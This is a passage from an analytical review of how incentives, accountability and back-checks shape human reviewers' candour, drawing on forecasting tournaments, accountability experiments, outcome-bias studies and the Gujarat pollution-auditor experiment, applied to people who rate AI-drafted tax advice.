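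*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a related problem in forecasting contests, where prizes for the top few places give forecasters a reason to distort their forecasts. If nine people say 70% and the prize goes to whoever comes closest, the tenth wins seven times in ten by saying 71%. One alternative is to reward each member of a group for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast. This gives members a reason to share what they know, but in a large group each person has little reason to work hard. Another suggestion is to keep winners' names secret, since a public ranking can tempt people to distort their forecasts as much as money does.

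An employer could instead charge reviewers for dissent that proves wrong. Reviewers would then dissent only when their chance of being right passed a threshold, as with risky advice. If the charge equals the reward, the threshold is 50%, so a reviewer with a 30% chance of being right would stay with the majority. But the charge also exposes reviewers to a new kind of loss, and one who already fears blame will want much better odds than 50% before speaking up.

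### Compensating honest failure

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) starts from the same problem as the tax example, where people see failures but not missed opportunities. In its model, an adviser shares her organisation's goals but also wants to look competent. She privately estimates each risky project's chance of success and recommends the project if the estimate is above a cutoff *c*. Nobody, including her, knows how competent she is.

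Lukyanov and Vlasova's earlier model assumed that a failure hurts a senior expert more than a success helps her. This model derives the caution from who makes risky recommendations. Suppose the adviser's confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere from 20% to 80%, and observers expect her to recommend at 60% or above. Her risky recommendations then succeed 70% of the time on average. Suppose also that half of all advisers are able, and that able ones read the evidence much better. In one example with these assumptions, the model's formulas put observers' belief that she is able at 57% after a success and 33% after a failure, compared with 50% beforehand.

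An adviser who is 70% confident expects to end up at 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 33% = 50%, the same as if she had given safe advice. At 60% confidence, she expects to end up at about 48%. She plays safe because observers judge her as if she were an average recommender, while she knows that this case is weaker than average.

Let *D* be the extra incentive she would need to recommend a project at the cutoff. If the organisation pays *t₊* after a success and *t₋* after a failure, the payments are just enough when

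*c* × *t₊* + (1 − *c*) × *t₋* = *D*

A payment made only after failure must therefore be *D*/(1 − *c*), and one made only after success must be *D*/*c*. With *c* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.1, the payments are 0.25 and about 0.167. Either has an expected value of 0.1 to an adviser who is exactly 60% confident of success.

The organisation can't see anyone's confidence, so it must make the same offer for every risky recommendation. Those recommendations fail 30% of the time on average, so failure protection costs an average of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 per recommendation. They succeed 70% of the time, so the success bonus costs 0.7 × 0.167, or about 0.117. Much of the bonus goes to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway. If *m* is the average confidence behind risky recommendations, the bonus costs *D*(*m* − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *c*)) more than failure protection. Lukyanov and colleagues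 prove that paying only after failure is always the cheapest way to reach a given cutoff, and the proof doesn't assume that advisers dislike risk.

The saving disappears if confidence doesn't vary between claims. In the tax example at *w* = 1, the candid draft trailed by 0.6 and every claim had an 80% chance of success. The firm could pay 0.75 after each success or 3 after each failure, and either would cost 0.6 per approval on average.

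Failure protection can take forms other than cash, such as a job guarantee or a form of process accountability that records whether the decision was defensible when the adviser made it. When an organisation can pay only part of what is needed after failure, Lukyanov and colleagues find that it should pay up to its limit and make up the difference with a success bonus. With a limit of 0.1 in the example, it would add a bonus of 0.1, for a total cost of 0.1 per recommendation.

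Paying the adviser after failure doesn't encourage her to recommend bad projects in the model, because it assumes that she shares in the gains and losses and that a success always leaves her better off than safe advice would. Without that stake, a large enough payment would lead her to recommend even the weakest projects. The model also leaves out how hard she works, so it can't show whether a protected accountant would still read the draft carefully. Lukyanov and colleagues acknowledge another limit, citing a finding by Chen (2015) that advisers who know their own ability may take too many risks, in which case protecting them from failure would make the problem worse.

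### Why some caution should remain

An organisation should never pay enough to remove all the excess caution. Suppose a success is worth 4 to the organisation and a failure costs it 6, so a project breaks even at a 60% chance of success. If reviewers recommend projects only above that cutoff, they make a risky recommendation in one case in three, and protecting them against failure costs 0.025 per case.

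If the firm lets the cutoff rise to 61%, it gives up the projects in one case in sixty. Those projects barely broke even and were worth 0.05 on average, so the loss is about 0.0008 per case. Payments fall by about 0.0010 even if *D* stays at 0.1, and *D* falls too, because less encouragement is needed to reach a more cautious target. Halving the step would halve the saving but quarter the loss, so a small enough step away from full correction always saves more than it loses, whatever the numbers.

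In Lukyanov and colleagues' example, the ideal cutoff is 50% and unpaid advisers use about 52.5%. The organisation, which bears the cost of the payments, does best at about 50.8%. In other cases, it does best to pay nothing. A client who misses a good deduction gets no share of what the accounting firm saved on payments, so the firm's best level of caution may still be too high for the client.

### When confidential review helps

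Organisations often have a colleague check a risky recommendation before anyone acts on it. Suppose the colleague catches some bad projects and never blocks a good one. If outsiders learn of a veto, it hurts the adviser's reputation as much as a failure would, because both show that she backed a bad project. In the example, outsiders' belief in her ability would fall to 33% either way. If the firm keeps vetoes secret, outsiders can't tell a blocked recommendation from safe advice. With a check that catches one bad project in twenty, a secret veto would leave their belief in her ability at just under 50%.

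A secret veto therefore partly replaces failure protection, so the organisation can pay less. This helps only while advisers still need encouragement. In Lukyanov and colleagues' example, a secret check removes that need once it catches about 5% of bad projects, and a public check does so at about 7%. Stronger checks make advisers too bold, since somebody else will stop many of their mistakes. The organisation then has to pay them to be cautious, which can cost more when vetoes are secret.

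To protect the adviser, secrecy must also hide the veto from whoever controls the adviser's career. In the model, the employer knows about every veto, but an outside market sets the adviser's reputation. Hiding a veto from outsiders does little to protect an accountant whose next promotion depends on the firm that blocked the recommendation.

### Warnings that remove their own evidence

Rules that pay for dissent depend on knowing the outcome, and Mann and Helbing explicitly exclude questions whose answers never become known. Review produces many such questions. If a reviewer warns that a claim will fail and the firm drops the claim, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Expert testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update were publicly proved right only because OpenAI released it anyway. If the company had held it back, their unease might have seemed needless.

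The outcomes that do appear can mislead. Suppose 60 of a reviewer's 100 warnings are right, and the firm heeds 90 and ignores 10. If it chose the 10 at random, about 6 would prove right. But a sensible firm ignores the warnings it finds least convincing, and perhaps only 2 of those prove right. The visible record then contains 2 correct warnings and 8 false alarms, although the reviewer was right 60% of the time.

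A bonus for dissent that proves right also gives reviewers a reason to want their warnings ignored. If a reviewer phones the partner in charge, the call may stop a bad claim, and then the reviewer gets no bonus. A cautious note deep in the file probably won't stop the claim, and the reviewer can cite it later to collect the bonus.

A reviewer who backs a bold draft against cautious colleagues has the reverse problem, because if the colleagues overrule the reviewer, the firm never files the claim and no result can prove the reviewer right. A bonus can reward this kind of dissent only if the firm sometimes acts on it. Protective advice usually means not acting, so this kind of dissent would also do the most to counter it.

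A developer with results for every case could train an AI system on them directly and would hardly need reviewers' ratings. Pay based on outcomes is more useful when results arrive late or for only a sample of cases, because it can improve ratings on the cases without results. The sample has to be fair, and one way to achieve that would be to ignore a random 5% of warnings and pay 20 times the usual bonus when one of those proves right. Reviewers would expect the same pay as if the firm tested every warning, and persuasive warnings would be as likely to be tested as weak ones. Ignoring warnings would be reckless with a patient's dose, but reasonable for small tax claims or for an AI system that testers can run in a simulation. Peer prediction doesn't need outcomes, because it pays reviewers according to how their answers relate to one another's.

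### Advice that nobody ever tests

In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who can prevent her own assessment from being tested. A client cannot start a project without her certificate. If her assessment is favourable, she can release or withhold the certificate. Once the client has it, he decides whether to go ahead and how hard to work. Success requires a sound project and enough effort, and everyone sees the result. The expert cares about the client's gains, but she also does routine work for a wage that depends on her reputation, and she dislikes uncertainty about that wage.

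When the expert withholds the certificate, her reputation stays the same, as it did after safe advice in Lukyanov and Vlasova's earlier model. If silence was her best choice this time, it will be next time too, so she may stay silent forever and never get the chance to prove her ability. According to Lukyanov and Vlasova, her silence depends on her dislike of income risk. Without that dislike, she would release every favourable certificate that a client was willing to use.

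Making a project easier for the client can cause this silence. Suppose an able expert's favourable assessments are right 90% of the time and a less able one's 60%, and observers think the two types equally likely. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 50% chance of success, a failure lowers the observers' belief that the expert is able from 50% to 44%. If easier work leads the client to raise that chance to 75%, a failure lowers the belief to 37%, because poor execution is now a less likely explanation. A success raises the belief to 60% in both cases. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the greater damage to the expert's reputation from failure can outweigh the better chance of success, so that making the client's effort easier ends all advice. A lower fixed cost of starting the project doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the client's effort unchanged. The proof doesn't show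 how common the effect is.

Something similar could happen in the accounting firm. If an AI system prepares every claim thoroughly, a reviewer whose approved claim fails can no longer blame missing paperwork. Better preparation would then make claims more likely to succeed, but it would also make any failure more damaging to the reviewer.

Success may not get the expert to advise again either. In one of Lukyanov and Vlasova's constructed examples, an expert with a modest reputation gives advice until a success raises her reputation and gives her more to lose. A bonus for having been proved right would reach her just as she stopped advising.

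Independent news about an expert's routine work helps, but slowly. If each period's routine work has a small chance of becoming public, observers eventually learn how able she is, and an able expert almost certainly returns to giving advice. With a 1% chance per period, an expert who starts out silent waits at least 100 periods on average before advising, and clients never recover what they lost in the meantime. An employer can shorten the wait with *back-checks*, in which someone independent repeats a reviewer's work on a random sample of cases without warning her. Back-checks reveal something about a reviewer's ability even if she approves only safe drafts and the firm never files a risky claim.

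## Controlled experiments on accountability and blinding

The economists' models assume that people adapt their advice to whoever will judge it. Psychologists have tested this by telling volunteers that they will have to justify their opinions. The experimenters vary what the volunteers know about their audience and compare them with people who answer anonymously.

### Facing an audience with known views

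In an experiment on first impressions (Tetlock, 1983), people who expected to justify their judgments paid more attention to all the evidence and revised their impressions when later evidence contradicted them. In other experiments, accountability led people to conform or to defend their mistakes. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tried to work out when each response occurs.

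They asked 325 people about four policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. Some of them knew nothing about this person's politics, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or conservative. Some participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts in confidence before rating the policies, and others rated the policies first.

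The table gives the average rating, from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal), and the complexity of the written thoughts, also on a scale from 1 to 7. Thoughts that consider only one side of an issue score 1 for complexity, and those that recognise both sides without connecting them score 3.

| Expected audience | Rating (wrote first) | Complexity (wrote first) | Rating (rated first) | Complexity (rated first) |
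|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

People who wrote before rating the policies shifted their ratings towards their audience's views if they knew those views. If they didn't, their ratings hardly changed but their thinking became more complex, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from either side. People who rated the policies first became more one-sided when they expected to face someone, as if they were collecting arguments for the position they had taken. Those who rated first and had no audience did not become more one-sided.

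Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform automatically, so they were surprised that those who rated first did not shift significantly towards their audience. The shift seems to have required time to think. It also appeared in the confidential notes, where people expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for people expecting a conservative. The shift in ratings was much smaller after controlling for these thoughts. Participants may have imagined the other person's arguments and partly persuaded themselves.

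An accountant who spends five minutes imagining a senior partner's objections to a deduction may likewise come to believe that the protective draft is better. Asking the accountant to rate honestly would not correct that belief. Asking for the rating before the written reasons might correct it, but the reasons would then tend to defend the rating, which would make them less useful to anyone checking it.

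Tetlock and colleagues also describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which people defending an earlier decision were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. This supports part of the case for rotating reviewers, since a newcomer has no earlier approvals to defend, though a newcomer can still learn what the new manager likes to hear.

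The 1989 experiment is limited as evidence about advice. Its policy questions had no correct answers, so it can show that participants' opinions changed but not that their judgment got worse. Most participants were also liberal, which probably made them less willing to shift towards a conservative audience's views.

### Professionals who know what their superiors value

Employers can't hide their preferences from staff as easily as experimenters can hide an audience's views from volunteers. In the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, employees of several advertising agencies privately judged 12 advertisements in a simulated meeting. They then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

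When they expected to justify themselves, staff moved towards what their own department valued. Account managers and researchers, who usually work for people who trust numbers, gave more weight to the consumer research, and creative staff, who usually work for people who trust personal judgment, gave it less. An accountant who has to justify an approval can likewise know that the firm dislikes disputes with the tax office without hearing the senior partner's opinion of the particular claim.

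Accountability had some benefit, because accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide. It also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A developer who gave more weight to confident ratings could therefore favor the ratings of people who expect to have to defend them.

Since departments were biased in different directions, averaging the ratings of a panel drawn from several departments might cancel out some of the bias, though not a fear of blame that all the departments share. The same panel would find it harder to agree in a meeting.

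*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) describes some experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made them cling to losing investments, give weight to uninformative details, or avoid risk and ambiguity, and this avoidance is close to protective advice.

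The 1989 experiment suggests that accountability improves thinking when people have not yet committed to a position and do not know what their audience wants to hear. What the audience rewards also matters. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that forecasters who answer to an audience that rewards humorous explanations have a reason to write comments that do nothing for accuracy. Reviewers rarely meet both conditions, because their audience often wants to avoid embarrassment and the reviewers usually know it.

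### Paying each person for accuracy

Paying reviewers for correct answers may not remove their reason to please others. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* tested the effects of paying for accuracy with 141 people in 23 groups. Each person answered 16 questions about places in London twice by moving a dot on a map. In some rounds, a star showed the average position of the group's first answers before the second attempt. Accuracy earned entries in a prize draw, based on the person's own answer under one pay scheme and on the group's average under the other.

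When people earned entries for their own accuracy, seeing the star brought their answers closer together and moved the group's average further from the truth. The estimated probability of each effect was over 99%. When people earned entries for the group's accuracy, there was little evidence that the star had any effect. But there was no strong evidence that the two pay schemes differed overall in either diversity or error. The experiment therefore suggests that individual pay becomes harmful when people can see what the others have answered, but it doesn't show that individual pay is harmful in itself.

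It is also unclear why the groups became less accurate. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the star, the group's average would not have changed. Perhaps the people with the best first answers moved furthest, or the star discouraged people from rethinking answers they would otherwise have improved.

Other experiments on pay have had mixed results. *The power of social influence* describes a study by Andersson and others in which individual incentives reduced conformity in predictions of stock prices. *How collective reward structure impedes group decision making* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports harm from group rewards. Employers can avoid much of the problem without resolving these differences if they collect each reviewer's rating before showing them anyone else's.

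The kind of incentive may also matter. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020) presents a model in which possible punishment gives people a reason to conform, while possible reward gives them a reason to stand out. Reviewers who expect blame for failures but little praise for successes would therefore stay close to their colleagues' ratings. A small accuracy bonus might not change that.

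### Outcome and process accountability in a forecasting tournament

Many researchers have preferred process accountability to outcome accountability, because being judged on results seemed to make people anxious and less careful in their thinking. Chang and colleagues object that most of the evidence came from single sessions in which the experimenters already knew the right answers and the best way to reach them. In their own, much longer test, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events from August 2014 to June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

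All the forecasters received the same training, which included advice to look up how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to three groups. Those in the outcome group answered only for the accuracy of their forecasts. Those in the process group answered for how well they made their forecasts, whether or not the forecasts proved accurate. Those in the hybrid group answered for both, with accuracy and process weighted equally.

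The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible answers. If a forecaster gives 75% to the outcome that happens and 25% to the one that doesn't, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2.

Half of the process score came from four counts of activity: forecasts per question, hyperlinks in written explanations, clicks on news stories and analytical comments. These activities had correlated with greater accuracy in earlier years of the tournament. For the other half, trained forecasters elsewhere in the tournament rated how useful the explanations were. The raters saw neither the writer's identity nor forecast, and an average of about 11 people rated each explanation.

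The table compares the Brier scores of the groups' combined forecasts (lower is better) and shows how often people changed their own forecasts after reading a member's explanation.

| Accountability | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.277 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 63%, and 0.330 corresponds to about 59%. The gap between the outcome and process groups was therefore modest. Individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

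The process group's explanations were the most persuasive, leading readers to change their forecasts more often. About 85% of changes improved accuracy, whichever group had written the explanation, and each change helped by about the same amount. Process accountability thus made people more helpful to others without making them better forecasters themselves.

This is some evidence that a process score can reward paperwork. In every group, forecasters who reported following the training guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest reason to follow them did worst. When a score rewards hyperlinks and comments, people can produce more of them without learning more about the subject they are forecasting, such as North Korea. Chang and colleagues told forecasters roughly how the activity score worked but not which activities counted, which should have made it harder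 to game. An employer might find it hard to keep that secret from its staff for years.

The groups also differed in their feedback. Members of the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group learned what had happened but didn't get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Part of the outcome group's advantage may have come from better feedback. If so, an employer could help reviewers learn from their results by telling them privately how accurate they were, without basing pay or promotion on it.

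Uneven dropout could also have affected the comparison. Among people who forecast alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group.

In a separate comparison, the combined forecasts of people who answered for outcomes scored 0.28, and those of people with no accountability scored 0.41. Chang and colleagues warn that the groups were not well matched. The group with no accountability also received no training or feedback. Training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because trained and untrained forecasters who answered for outcomes had almost the same scores. Still, this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between outcome and process accountability.

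### Judging a decision after seeing the result

The Brier score applies the same formula to lucky and unlucky forecasts, and luck tends to even out over 100 questions. A manager who looks at one failed tax claim has no such average and may decide that the accountant's thinking was poor. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they have all the information the decision-maker had.

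In one experiment, 20 students judged medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation to relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though it kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all such pairs of cases, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher. The students rated the successful case higher in 44% of pairs, the failed case higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the experiment probably understated the effect of outcomes on ratings.

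Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Those told that the operation had succeeded rated the decision higher than those told that it had failed, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the success group would rate the decision above a random person from the failure group between 71% and 78% of the time. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

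This suggests that telling a judge to ignore the result is not enough, and that a firm has to keep it out of the file. The firm's choice of cases must not reveal the result either. As Baron and Hershey note, organisations seldom hold inquiries into decisions that turned out well. A judge who receives a file because a client complained can guess how the claim ended. An outcome-blind judge should therefore receive a random mix of successes and failures.

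Baron and Hershey found a related bias in judgments of monetary gambles. People thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly than when it turned out well. A firm can rarely judge accountants this way for rejecting good claims, because it almost never sees what an unclaimed deduction would have brought.

Using the result to judge a decision can still be reasonable when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to misrepresent it. This is a problem for outcome-blind review, because the accountant usually writes the file. An accountant who expects a blind judge may add every possible reason for the decision and leave out any private doubts. Someone who back-checks the decision from the client's original records would be harder to mislead.

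Blinding an assessor to identities solves a different problem, favouritism. In clinical trials, researchers can measure the effect of blinding by having two assessors score the same patients, with only one assessor knowing who received the treatment. A firm could similarly give the same 50 cases to two assessors and tell only one of them which accountant had approved each case and which colleagues had agreed. A consistent gap between their scores would show how much the names affected the scoring.

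The raters in Chang and colleagues' tournament were blind to who had written each explanation. They were also blind to the outcome, because they were still forecasting the same questions. Yet the process group, which was scored on these ratings and the activity counts but not on accuracy, was the least accurate of the three groups. Blinding can keep favouritism and hindsight out of a score, but the score still isn't useful if it measures the wrong thing.

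### How each kind of score can go wrong

Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts, who, like reviewers, may tell superiors things they dislike and may wait years for the facts to emerge. One of their arguments for outcome scores is that such scores protect dissenters, much as whistleblower laws do. Colleagues may accuse an analyst with an unpopular view of sloppy reasoning, and only a record of results can later repair the damage to the analyst's career. Tetlock and Mellers also worry that analysts who answer for process will spend their energy on impressing superiors with their rigour.

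Outcome scores have their own problems. Analysts who fear being wrong may stay close to the consensus because an agency can't dismiss everyone. Managers can also manipulate the numbers. At the food company Heinz, division managers who earned bonuses only when profits rose changed the dates of shipments and paid for services in advance. Analysts could likewise add easy questions to their forecasting list or persuade someone to count a miss as almost right. Reviewers who can choose their cases could improve their records by choosing simple ones.

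Luck also matters more when a reviewer has few cases. If each of an accountant's claims has an 80% chance of success, four or more out of ten will fail about one time in eight. Over 100 claims, a failure rate of 40% or more would practically never happen by chance. Forecasters in the tournament had many questions and learned the outcomes quickly, so outcome scores were fairer to them than they would be to someone who signs a few large tax returns a year.

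In the tax example, a badly designed outcome score would make protective advice more attractive. At *w* = 1, the candid draft rated 4 and the protective draft 4.6. Suppose the firm now deducts 5 points from an accountant whenever an approved claim fails. The candid draft drops by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to 3, while the protective draft stays at 4.6 because it makes no claim that could fail.

Scoring the accountant's forecasts would avoid this. The firm could ask for the probability that each claim would succeed if filed, whether or not the accountant would approve it. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest answers. An accountant who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.42 by saying so, and 0.50 by saying either 50% or 90%. The score therefore penalizes excessive caution as much as excessive confidence. An accountant could still give an honest forecast of 80% and refuse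 to approve the claim, but the firm would then have a record that they turned down a claim they expected to win.

The firm would also need to set the baseline carefully, because unfiled claims get no score. If it simply added up Brier scores as penalties, accountants would do best by preventing every filing. It could instead subtract each score from 0.5, the score anyone gets by always forecasting 50%. An accountant who honestly forecasts 80% expects a score of 0.32, and so gains 0.18 on average when the client files. But an accountant could also profit from filing a hopeless claim and correctly predicting its failure, so the firm shouldn't let people file claims merely to improve their scores.

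The hybrid group in Chang and colleagues' tournament was nearly as persuasive as the process group and lost little accuracy, which offers some support for combining the two kinds of accountability. An accounting firm might do this by scoring forecasts against results and having a judge who doesn't know the results review a sample of the written reasons. Chang and colleagues tried only a 50-50 weighting, and they suggest that the best weighting will depend on how reliably a good process leads to good results.

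Tetlock and Mellers also question whether more accountability improves judgment or only changes which mistakes people make. Three analysts might be equally good at telling whether a country is building nuclear weapons but need different amounts of evidence before raising an alarm. Pressure from above could turn the most relaxed analyst into the most alarmist without making anyone better at reading the evidence. Protective advice is a shift of this kind, and an employer that counts only failed claims could mistake it for better judgment.

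### What participants stand to lose

Nobody in these experiments risked losing a promotion or being sued. The participants in the 1989 study expected one conversation with a stranger who had no power over them. They felt more nervous than people who answered anonymously (4.30 compared with 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also reported having more fun. The London map groups spent about 25 minutes trying to win entries in a prize draw. *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) held people accountable for rating someone else's work, a task close to a reviewer's, but the raters were 247 undergraduates and the study took two sessions within two weeks.

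Chang and colleagues' forecasters took part for ten months, but they were volunteers with little to lose beyond their scores and ranking. Their results suggest that outcome accountability can improve accuracy when mistakes have minor consequences for the forecaster. If a single failure could have ended their careers, the same people might have avoided hard questions or copied the consensus. An experimenter could test this by varying the penalty for a bad score while keeping the questions and feedback the same.

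Short experiments also give participants little time to build a reputation. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's models, experts can become more cautious because success has given them more to lose. A volunteer who arrives as a stranger and leaves after half an hour never has that much to lose. The volunteer also doesn't have to wait years for a tax dispute to end, or keep working with colleagues after contradicting them.

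Random assignment also removes people's choice of workplace. It is the right way to measure how a rule affects a given group, but a real employer's rule also affects who joins and leaves. If a firm punishes every failed claim, the accountants most willing to give candid advice may move elsewhere. The firm's ratings would then become more protective even if no individual accountant's ratings had changed.

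## Field studies of auditors and loan officers, and the rules for AI auditors

Auditors and bank loan officers have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. An auditor who reports a problem may lose the client, and a loan officer who admits that a borrower is in trouble may lose part of her portfolio. Economists have studied what happened when a regulator or a bank changed who chose these people, who paid them, who checked their work or how long they stayed with one client. Their findings apply to the accountants who review AI advice and to outside evaluators who test AI systems for the companies that build them.

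### Plants that picked their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the standard system, each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. If the readings are too high, the regulator can fine the plant, cut off its water and electricity, or close it.

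The auditor's main risk here is that the plant could hire somebody else next year, so a lenient report protects the auditor. In the tax example, the accountant's risk encouraged caution instead.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose it. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But a firm that reached this limit needed another plant to hire it, so a reputation for leniency still helped it get work. The regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

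The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the standard one.

| Power over the auditor | Standard audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The plant | A random draw by the researchers |
| Paying | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
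| Checking | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings |
| Rotating | A limit of three years in a row at one plant | A new draw each year |
| Dismissing | The plant, by hiring someone else, or the regulator, by withdrawing certification | The regulator, by withdrawing certification |

Auditors knew about these back-checks, but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they checked. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

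### How much the auditors' reports changed

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the standard system, without using the results to judge the auditors there. The colleges found 56% of pollutant readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 85%, so about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that band.

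Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of dust readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit at a plant in the new scheme than at one in the old scheme. So the improvement can't come only from the scheme attracting more honest firms. The same firm can also report candidly to one client and leniently to another in the same season, depending on who holds the power shown in the table above.

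Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor might ignore the back-checks to keep a reputation for leniency. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And a randomly chosen auditor who was paid less than the work costs would still have a reason to invent numbers.

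The evidence on two parts of the new scheme, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, is weaker because it comes from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution under the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old scheme stayed flat. Under the old scheme, audit firms that had just had a back-check at one of their plants reported more accurately, apparently because they realised it could happen there too.

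The bonus was probably too small to explain honest reporting by itself. The researchers estimated that taking the readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. An auditor in the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and would keep about 26,500 after that cost. One who invented every number and ranked in the bottom quarter would earn 35,000 rupees and keep all of it. On these averages, cheating still paid better unless the auditor also feared losing certification or future work in the scheme.

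### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Plants in the new scheme polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. With the average so far above the limit, it is unsurprising that the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

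The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were real, citing those plants' long records of violations among other evidence.

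The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered as much as the honesty of the reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. If it had never acted, honest reports would have given plants little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funder, also describes a second experiment, in which retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections. Plants in that group received about four inspections a year instead of two and got more citations for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated drop was about 0.1 standard deviations, and the analysis was preliminary, so extra inspections may have had a smaller effect that the study could not detect. Still,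 doubling the number of inspections reduced pollution less than changing whom the auditors depended on.

### What a back-check can measure

An employer could apply much of this to the people who review AI advice. It could assign a reviewer to each case at random, pay a fixed fee that covers careful reading, and have an outsider repeat a random fifth of the reviews. The accountant's client or line manager would then have no say in who reviews the next draft.

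Accuracy pay is harder to copy. In Gujarat a second instrument measured the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges' readings contained some error, because emissions vary from day to day, but the colleges had no reason to favour the auditor. A second accountant who repeats a review gives another opinion rather than a measurement. If both accountants work for firms that dread tax disputes, both may favour the protective draft, and a bonus for agreement would encourage the yes men Prendergast described. Back-checks can show whether a reviewer read the file and got the facts right. They can correct a preference for protective advice only if the back-checker doesn't share it.

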